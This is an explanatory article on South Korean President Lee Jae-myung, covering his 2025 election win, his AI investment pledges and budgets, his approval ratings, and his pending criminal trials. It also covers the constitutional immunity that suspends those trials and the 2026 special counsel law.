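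The Korea Times' *Final vote count* (2025) gives the National Election Commission's result for 3 June:

| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Jae-myung | Democratic Party | 17,287,513 | 49.42% |
| Kim Moon-soo | People Power Party | 14,395,639 | 41.15% |
| Lee Jun-seok | Reform Party | 2,917,523 | 8.34% |
| Kwon Young-guk | Democratic Labor Party | 344,150 | 0.98% |
| Song Jin-ho | Independent | 35,797 | 0.10% |

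The commission put turnout at 79.4 percent, the highest since 1997, according to Asia Economy's *Final Voter Turnout for 21st Presidential Election Hits 79.4%*. Lee's term began early the next morning, as soon as the commission confirmed the result.

Lee won by 8.27 points, but his share of the vote was only 1.6 points higher than in 2022. Kim and Lee Jun-seok together received 25,649 more votes than he did. The conservatives had won over their strongest potential spoiler in 2022 but failed to do so in 2025. Some of Lee Jun-seok's supporters would never have voted for Kim, so a united right might still have lost. Even so, martial law won Lee Jae-myung fewer new voters than the margin suggests.

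His support among men in their 20s fell to 24.0 percent in the exit poll, from 36.3 percent three years earlier, placing him third in that group behind Lee Jun-seok and Kim. Asia Economy's *Exit Polls Show Lee Jaemyung's Landslide* reports that his support among women in their 20s was almost unchanged at 58.1 percent. His strongest support came from voters in their 40s, 72.7 percent of whom chose him. These figures may be slightly too high, since the exit poll overestimated his national share by 2.3 points.

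### Promises and views on AI

In April 2025, in one of his campaign's first policy announcements, Lee promised to bring investment in AI to 100 trillion won, using public money to attract private investors. He also promised a free AI service for everyone in the country.

Lee's first full budget, 728 trillion won for 2026, partly funded the investment pledge by nearly tripling AI spending to 10.1 trillion won. Five years at that rate would total about 50 trillion won, so the rest would have to come from companies or the new National Growth Fund, a 150 trillion won fund for strategic industries, not all of which has to go to AI. For 2027 he proposed a budget of 820.9 trillion won, with AI data centres, semiconductors and "physical AI" (AI that runs robots and other machines) as its three main projects, according to Ji's *Record 2027 budget aims at 'growth for all'* (2026).

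Lee gave his most specific idea about sharing the gains in March 2025, when he said that if South Korea produced a company like the chipmaker Nvidia and the public held 30 percent of it, people might depend less on taxes. Conservatives attacked the idea as hostile to business. It was consistent with the data dividend he had tried in Gyeonggi, which also treated citizens as part-owners of a new industry. In his 2027 budget speech he warned of "K-shaped growth", in which some industries and regions pull ahead while others fall behind, and called his plan a "growth-sharing budget". Sharing growth through public spending is much more conventional than giving the public a stake in companies.

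Lee has said less about the dangers of AI. When he chaired a United Nations Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, he borrowed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, which may or may not grow up to be dangerous. He also warned that AI could widen inequality and threaten security if countries were unprepared. In November 2026 he told his cabinet that using AI to cheat in exams was comparable to manipulating share prices. Fairness is the most consistent theme in these remarks, and in his budgets he treats AI mainly as an industry to build.

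### His standing in office

Lee took office with a parliamentary majority, which Yoon never had, and used it quickly. In 2025 parliament changed company law so that directors owe a duty to shareholders as well as to the company, which weakened the families that control the large conglomerates. Another law let subcontractors' unions bargain directly with the client company. The government also capped mortgages in the Seoul area at 600 million won to restrain house prices.

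Lee repaired relations with China. He hosted Xi Jinping in October 2025 and visited China the following January, the first South Korean president to do so since 2019. He had less success with North Korea. In June 2025 he switched off the loudspeakers that broadcast propaganda across the border, and the North silenced its own within hours. But Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the North Korean leader, later said her government had no interest in talks with Seoul.

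In April 2026 some polls put Lee's approval near 70 percent, and his party made strong gains in the local elections of 3 June. Young men remained an exception, with 55.8 percent of men aged 18 to 29 backing People Power Party candidates and 33.0 percent backing Democrats, according to the exit poll in Kim's *Young men lean conservative, young women progressive* (2026).

His approval rating fell soon after the elections, from 57 to 51 percent over two weeks in June, according to Gallup Korea. The Korea Times' *Lee's approval rating sinks to lowest point since taking office* (2026) reported that critics cited the economy, housing and alleged irregularities at the National Election Commission. On 18 September his rating fell to 37 percent, its fourth record low in a row, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee's approval rating falls to new low of 37%* (2026).

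That same day Lee held a press conference to deny that he was trying to stay in power. He had campaigned on replacing the single five-year presidential term with up to two four-year terms, and opponents suspected that he wanted the second term for himself. "I have absolutely no intention of seeking reelection," he said, as Jung reported in *Lee says 'no intention' of reelection, maintains constitutional reform push* (2026). He added that the constitution would not allow it anyway. Under the constitution, an amendment to extend the presidency or permit re-election cannot apply to the president in office when it is proposed. Lee still supports the change for his successors.

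Gallup's latest poll, published on 4 December 2026, put approval of Lee at 40 percent and disapproval at 50. His approval rating had stayed between 39 and 41 percent for eight weeks, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee's approval rating falls back to 40% after 2-week rise* (2026). Other pollsters' results differ considerably. One put his approval at 36.3 percent that week, and in mid-September their figures ranged from about 35 to 49 percent. In the Gallup poll, a quarter of those who approved of him gave diplomacy as their reason. Among those who disapproved, 18 percent named the economy and the cost of living, and 17 percent named housing, a major factor in his 2022 defeat.

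## The criminal cases and why his trials are suspended

On 16 July 2020 the Supreme Court overturned, by seven votes to five, a conviction that would have ended Lee's governorship. During televised debates in the 2018 campaign, a rival asked whether he had tried to have his elder brother committed to a psychiatric hospital, and Lee said no. As mayor, he had told city health officials to pursue it. An appeal court fined him 3 million won in September 2019 for misleading voters. The Supreme Court majority reasoned that candidates in a debate answer on the spot, and that an evasive answer is different from publishing a falsehood. The dissenters thought Lee had gone beyond evasion and told voters the opposite of the truth. The appeal court acquitted him in October 2020.

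The fine mattered because, under the Public Official Election Act, a fine of 1 million won or more for an election offence strips politicians of the office they won and bars them from standing again for five years. A prison sentence, even a suspended one, bars them for ten. Only a final judgment has these effects, so a politician can stay in office and campaign while appeals continue.

The 2018 case included two other charges of false statements, and every court acquitted Lee of both. One concerned his denial that he had helped impersonate a prosecutor in the Park View affair. The other concerned his boast that he had recovered 550.3 billion won for Seongnam from the Daejang-dong project. Prosecutors later brought more serious charges over both subjects.

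### The Daejang-dong project

Daejang-dong is a neighbourhood in the south of Seongnam. The state housing corporation had planned to develop it but withdrew in June 2010, the month Lee was elected mayor, and private developers hoped to take over. Lee wanted the city to keep the profits. In 2015 the new Seongnam Urban Development Corporation chose private investors by tender and set up a joint company with them.

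In *MB Influence Shifts Private Development to Lee Jae-myung Style Public Development*, the Asia Business Daily traced the investments and profits. The city's corporation put in 2.5 billion won for half the shares. Hwacheon Daeyu, a firm owned by the former journalist Kim Man-bae, and its associates put in 350 million won for 7 percent. Financial companies held the rest. The corporation received profits first, up to a fixed sum, and almost everything above that went to the holders of the 7 percent. House prices then rose sharply. The corporation received about 183 billion won in dividends, or 73 won for every won invested, while Kim's group received 404 billion won, or more than 1,150 won for every won invested.

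Prosecutors indicted Lee on 22 March 2023 for breach of trust. They accused him of removing an agreement that would have given the corporation a share of any extra profit (Nam, 2023, *Main opposition leader indicted, faces calls to resign*). They calculated that the corporation should have received 672.5 billion won, or 70 percent of a total profit of about 960.7 billion. It was paid 183 billion, which leaves the alleged loss of 489.5 billion won. This figure depends heavily on the assumed 70 percent share. When prosecutors charged the developers in 2021, they had alleged a loss of "at least" 182.7 billion won (The Asia Business Daily, *Judged to Have Gained About 700 Billion KRW from the 'Daejang-dong Project'*).

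Lee argues that the city would have received far less from a purely private project. His figure of 550.3 billion won combines the cash dividend with a park and other public works that the developers had to pay for. He says that a fixed sum protected the city if prices fell, and that in March 2015 the private investors expected to make only about 180 billion won. His side attributed their profits above that amount to luck.

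On 31 October 2025 the Seoul Central District Court convicted five people. Kim and Yoo Dong-gyu, a former senior official of the city's corporation, each received eight years in prison. Jung Min-yong, a lawyer at the corporation, received six years, the accountant Jung Young-hak five and the lawyer Nam Wook four. The judges found that insiders had in effect picked the developers before the tender, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Daejang-dong Development Corruption' First Trial*. They also found that the developers had expected profits of more than 400 billion won, before the cost of the park, but had understated them to make the corporation's fixed sum look like half. So the windfall was due less to luck than Lee's side suggested.

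But the judges rejected the charge of aggravated breach of trust, which requires strict proof of the amount lost. They said nobody could accurately calculate what the corporation would have earned, so they convicted the five of ordinary breach of trust instead. Lee faces the same aggravated charge over the same 489.5 billion won, the prosecutors' best-known figure, which they have already failed to prove once in court.

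The harder question for Lee's own trial is what he knew. His party cited a passage in which the judges said he appeared to have decided how to acquire the land without knowing how far Yoo and the developers were colluding. The Asia Business Daily's *DPK on Daejang-dong Verdict* reports that the party called on prosecutors to drop the case at once. The judges also described Yoo as a go-between for the developers and the city's senior management when key decisions were made, and the People Power Party took the verdict as confirmation of corruption under Mayor Lee. Lee was not a defendant, and the judgment leaves either outcome possible in his own trial, though the passage about his knowledge helps him.

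Prosecutors have not charged Lee with taking money from the project. They had suspected that the developers promised his side 42.8 billion won, but left the allegation out of his indictment while pursuing his aide Jeong Jin-sang over it. The Blue Roof's *Indictment Against Lee Jae-myung Makes No Reference to Any Money Paid*, which is sympathetic to Lee, concludes that prosecutors had no evidence. Prosecutors said at the time that they were still investigating.

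In November 2025 prosecutors decided not to appeal against the verdicts on the five. Conservatives suspected that Lee's government had pressed them into it. The justice minister, Jung Sung-ho, denied ordering the decision and said he had only advised prosecutors to consider the matter carefully. The decision made it difficult to seek more of the developers' profits through the criminal courts, according to Financial News' *Is It Possible to Recover the 780 Billion Won Daejang-dong Criminal Proceeds?* (2025). The court had ordered the five to forfeit about 47 billion won, while prosecutors said the private side had gained 788.6 billion.

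### The other charges

The same trial covers three more cases from Seongnam. In one, over another housing project called Wirye, prosecutors accuse Lee of giving developers inside information that earned them 21.1 billion won. Courts have acquitted all five other people tried over Wirye, and the acquittals became final in January 2026.

The second case concerns Seongnam FC, the city's football club. Four companies, including Naver and Doosan Construction, paid the club 13.35 billion won in sponsorship, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Lee Jae-myung Without Detention Over 'Daejang-dong and Seongnam FC' Allegations*. Prosecutors say the companies received building permits and changes of land use in return. The charge is third-party bribery, in which the money goes to someone other than the official. Lee maintains that the sponsorships were legitimate advertising deals.

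In Baekhyeon-dong, the city rezoned green land by four steps so that a developer could build flats. Prosecutors allege Lee favoured the developer at the expense of the city's corporation. Lee said the land ministry had threatened to accuse city officials of neglecting their duty. The Asia Business Daily reported that prosecutors found no ministry request for a four-step change and concluded that the city had acted on its own. Lee's remark about the threat also became part of his election-law case.

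Two trials concern his time as governor of Gyeonggi. In the first, prosecutors say that Ssangbangwool, an underwear maker, sent North Korea 8 million dollars on the province's behalf in 2019 and 2020: 5 million for a farming project that Gyeonggi had promised and 3 million for a visit by Lee. He denies any involvement. Lee Hwa-young, his vice-governor for peace, is serving seven years and eight months. On 3 November 2026, Lee Hwa-young asked for a retrial, citing intelligence documents and a recording of a prosecutor's telephone call, according to iNews24's *'조작기소 특검법' 시행 눈앞* (2026). The court has not yet decided. Lee Hwa-young's conviction makes the payments harder for Lee Jae-myung to dismiss, but does not settle whether he knew of them. In the other case, prosecutors accuse Lee Jae-myung of using a provincial credit card and other public money for private expenses of about 107 million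 won.

The perjury case stems from Park View. Prosecutors say Lee asked a former aide to the mayor of Seongnam to testify falsely in his favour at the trial over his 2018 campaign. A court acquitted Lee in November 2024, and prosecutors appealed.

### Two votes on his arrest

While parliament is sitting, the police cannot detain one of its members without its consent. On 27 February 2023, 139 members voted to allow Lee's arrest over Daejang-dong and Seongnam FC and 138 voted against. The motion failed because abstentions and spoiled ballots left it short of a majority of those present. Lee's party held well over half the seats, so dozens of its members had not voted to protect him in the secret ballot.

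Lee kept the party leadership after he was indicted the following month. Party rules suspended a leader charged with corruption, but the party had added an exception for political persecution in August 2022, when Lee became leader. Nam reported that the party applied the exception within hours.

In September 2023, while Lee was on hunger strike, prosecutors asked for his arrest again, over Baekhyeon-dong, the North Korean payments and the alleged perjury. On 21 September parliament consented by 149 votes to 136, one more than it needed. A judge still had to approve the warrant, and six days later he refused. He thought the perjury allegation had substance, but he found too little direct evidence of Lee's role in Baekhyeon-dong and considered the North Korea allegations open to dispute. He also saw little risk that the leader of the opposition would destroy evidence. The refusal kept Lee out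 of jail before the 2024 parliamentary election, but the charges remained.

### The election-law case

The case that came closest to keeping Lee out of the presidency concerned two statements he made in 2021. In a broadcast interview, he complained that opponents had doctored a photograph to make it look as if he had golfed with Kim Moon-ki, a city development corporation official who had worked on Daejang-dong. At a parliamentary audit, he blamed the Baekhyeon-dong rezoning on the ministry's threat.

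On 15 November 2024 a court found both statements false and sentenced him to a year in prison, suspended for two years. If the sentence had been upheld, he would have lost his seat and been barred from elections for ten years. On 26 March 2025 the Seoul High Court acquitted him. It held that his complaint about the photograph did not amount to denying that he had played golf, and it treated his remark about the ministry as an opinion.

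The Supreme Court reversed the acquittal by ten votes to two on 1 May, 33 days before the presidential election. The ruling, *2025도4697 공직선거법위반* (2025), sent the case back to the High Court, which had to follow the Supreme Court's finding of guilt and decide only the sentence. The justices considered how an ordinary voter would have understood the words, whereas in 2020 the court had given more leeway to a candidate answering in a live debate. That difference provides a legal basis for the two outcomes, but the second ruling came about five weeks after the acquittal, and its speed convinced many Democrats that the court was interfering in the election.

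The High Court first set a hearing for 15 May, then moved it to 18 June at the request of Lee's lawyers. On 9 June, five days after Lee took office, it postponed the hearing without setting a new date, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee's 'Election Law Remand Trial' Postponed* (2025). It cited Article 84 of the constitution as the reason.

### Two readings of Article 84

Under Article 84, a president "shall not be subject to criminal prosecution while in office", except for insurrection or treason. The Korean word for "prosecution", *sochu*, ordinarily means bringing charges. On that reading, prosecutors cannot indict a sitting president, but a trial that began before the inauguration can continue. Na Kyung-won, a People Power Party lawmaker and former judge, took this view in The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Postpones President Lee's Election Law Trial* and accused the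 court of bowing to Lee. Han Dong-hoon, a former justice minister, also argued that Article 84 does not order existing trials to stop.

The High Court read "prosecution" as covering everything that follows from an indictment, including the trial. Supporters of this reading argue that the clause is meant to let a president govern without fighting a criminal case. The Suwon District Court used similar reasoning on 22 July 2025, when it postponed the North Korea trial so that Lee could concentrate on his duties. That was the last of his five trials to stop (Seo, 2025, *Lee President's 5 Trials All Suspended*). The trials of his co-defendants in that case continued.

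The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word better, but the immunity makes more sense under the broad one. A trial takes up far more of a president's time than an indictment, so it would be odd to forbid indictments and allow trials. However, the broad reading lets a defendant stop his own trial by winning an election. The narrow reading is awkward too, because it would let a court disqualify a sitting president, when the constitution otherwise allows removal only by impeachment.

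No higher court has settled the matter. By July 2025 the Constitutional Court had dismissed all four complaints about the suspension at the preliminary stage, according to The Asia Business Daily's *All Four Constitutional Complaints Against Suspension of President Lee Jaemyung's Trial Dismissed*. In one case, the court said it could not review a clause of the constitution itself. Lee's party had prepared a law requiring courts to suspend a president's trials, but put it off after the judges suspended his trials themselves. The suspension therefore rests on separate decisions by the judges in each case. The trials can resume when Lee's term ends in June 2030, unless they are ended before then.

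### The special counsel

On 30 April 2026, Democratic Party lawmakers introduced a bill for a special counsel to investigate whether prosecutors under Yoon had fabricated cases against Lee and other liberals. The original bill also let the special counsel decide whether to continue existing prosecutions, including Lee's. In June, Lee said that a wrongful indictment should be cancelled. After criticism from inside and outside the party, he asked parliament in September to remove this power, which it did.

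Parliament passed the bill on 6 November while the People Power Party boycotted the vote. It covers 12 cases, six of them involving Lee, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel bill on alleged fabricated indictments introduced at plenary session* (2026). Most of the others date from Moon Jae-in's presidency. The six involving Lee cover the charges in all five of his trials, but prosecutors can withdraw an indictment only before a first-instance verdict. If they do, the court closes the case without ruling on guilt.

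| Trial | Where it stopped | Can prosecutors still withdraw the charges? |
|---|---|---|
| Daejang-dong, Wirye, Baekhyeon-dong and Seongnam FC | Seoul Central District Court, before a verdict | Yes |
| Payments to North Korea | Suwon District Court, before a verdict | Yes |
| Provincial credit card | Suwon District Court, before a verdict | Yes |
| False election statements | Seoul High Court, after the Supreme Court's reversal | No, the first verdict came in November 2024 |
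| Inducing perjury | Seoul High Court, on appeal from an acquittal | No, the first verdict came in November 2024 |

Deleting the clause did not fully settle who may withdraw the charges. The law still gives the special counsel a prosecutor's powers under the Criminal Procedure Act, and iNews24 reports that some lawyers think these include withdrawing charges. The opposing argument, that parliament deliberately removed that power, seems stronger. But the prosecution service could still act on the special counsel's findings.

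The two cases that prosecutors cannot withdraw could end in other ways. Since October 2026, courts have had to dismiss an indictment that rests on a seriously unlawful investigation or a clear abuse of the prosecutor's discretion. Opponents said that the Democratic Party had written this rule for Lee. The party replied that his trials would not proceed during his term anyway, according to iNews24's *野 '공소기각' 공세에* (2026). That is true, but the rule will still be in force when they resume. A pending bill would remove the penalty for candidates' false statements about their "acts", the part of the law used against Lee. The government also wants to abolish the offence of breach of trust, which could weaken the main Daejang-dong charge.

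### Who chose the investigator

The law let the Democratic Party, the People Power Party and the small, liberal Rebuilding Korea Party nominate one candidate each, and the president would choose among them. The People Power Party refused, arguing that Lee had a conflict of interest in appointing someone to investigate his cases, according to The Korea Times' *Lee appoints ruling party-backed lawyer as special counsel* (2026). On 30 November Lee appointed Lee Im-seong, a former prosecutor whom the Democratic Party had nominated.

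The president could have kept some distance from the choice by letting the deadline pass, since the older of the two nominees would then have taken the post automatically. He said the day before that it was better to use his authority and take responsibility than to avoid it, according to iNews24's *李, '조작기소 특검'에 檢 출신 이임성 임명* (2026).

Lee's office answers the objection by saying that he followed the procedure in the law. The Democratic Party adds that an independent inquiry is needed to find out whether prosecutors, intelligence officers and state auditors abused their powers, and that charges based on fabricated evidence should be dropped. *Special counsel bill deepens partisan rift over impact on Lee's suspended trials* (Yi, 2026) sets out both sides. The office's answer is weak, since Lee's own party wrote the procedure. The party's argument is a good reason to hold an inquiry, but not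 to let Lee, its main beneficiary, choose who runs it. The People Power Party's boycott also left him with no conservative nominee to consider.

Lee Im-seong was a legal adviser to Gyeonggi while Lee Jae-myung was governor and handled about 50 consultations for the province. He says the post came automatically with his position as head of a regional bar association, and that he met Lee Jae-myung only at ceremonies. He has also criticised taking investigative powers away from prosecutors and signed a statement against impeaching Chief Justice Cho Hee-dae, who presided over the May 2025 ruling. Pressian's *李대통령, '조작기소 특검'에 與 추천 이임성 임명* (2026) reports that these positions made him a surprising choice for the Democratic Party.

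At a press conference on 1 December, he said his job was to establish the facts. Asked whether he could still withdraw charges through his general powers as a prosecutor, he replied that he was no scholar and found it hard to say, according to iNews24's *"명경지수 자세로 수사" 이임성* (2026). Former senior prosecutors have formed a group to challenge the law's constitutionality and help any prosecutors he investigates.

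The new justice minister, Lee Yong-cheol, once worked at the same law firm as the president and joined his transition team in Seongnam in 2010. Conservatives suspect that he will order prosecutors to drop the cases. On 30 November, his first day, he said that the decision was theirs and that he would not "rashly exercise" his authority to issue orders the public would find hard to accept, according to The Korea Times' *New justice minister says prosecutors will decide whether to drop indictments* (2026). He did not rule out such an order. In October, the head of the Seoul Central prosecution office had told parliament that his office had never considered withdrawing the charges against the president.

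The special counsel has up to 20 days to prepare and 180 to investigate, so his investigation could run until mid-June 2027. He can employ up to 309 people, including 20 prosecutors, but some prosecutors have said they would rather take leave than investigate their colleagues. On 4 December he asked the president of the Seoul Bar Association to recommend lawyers to work as investigators, according to Segye Ilbo's *이임성 조작기소 특검, 서울변회장 만나* (2026).
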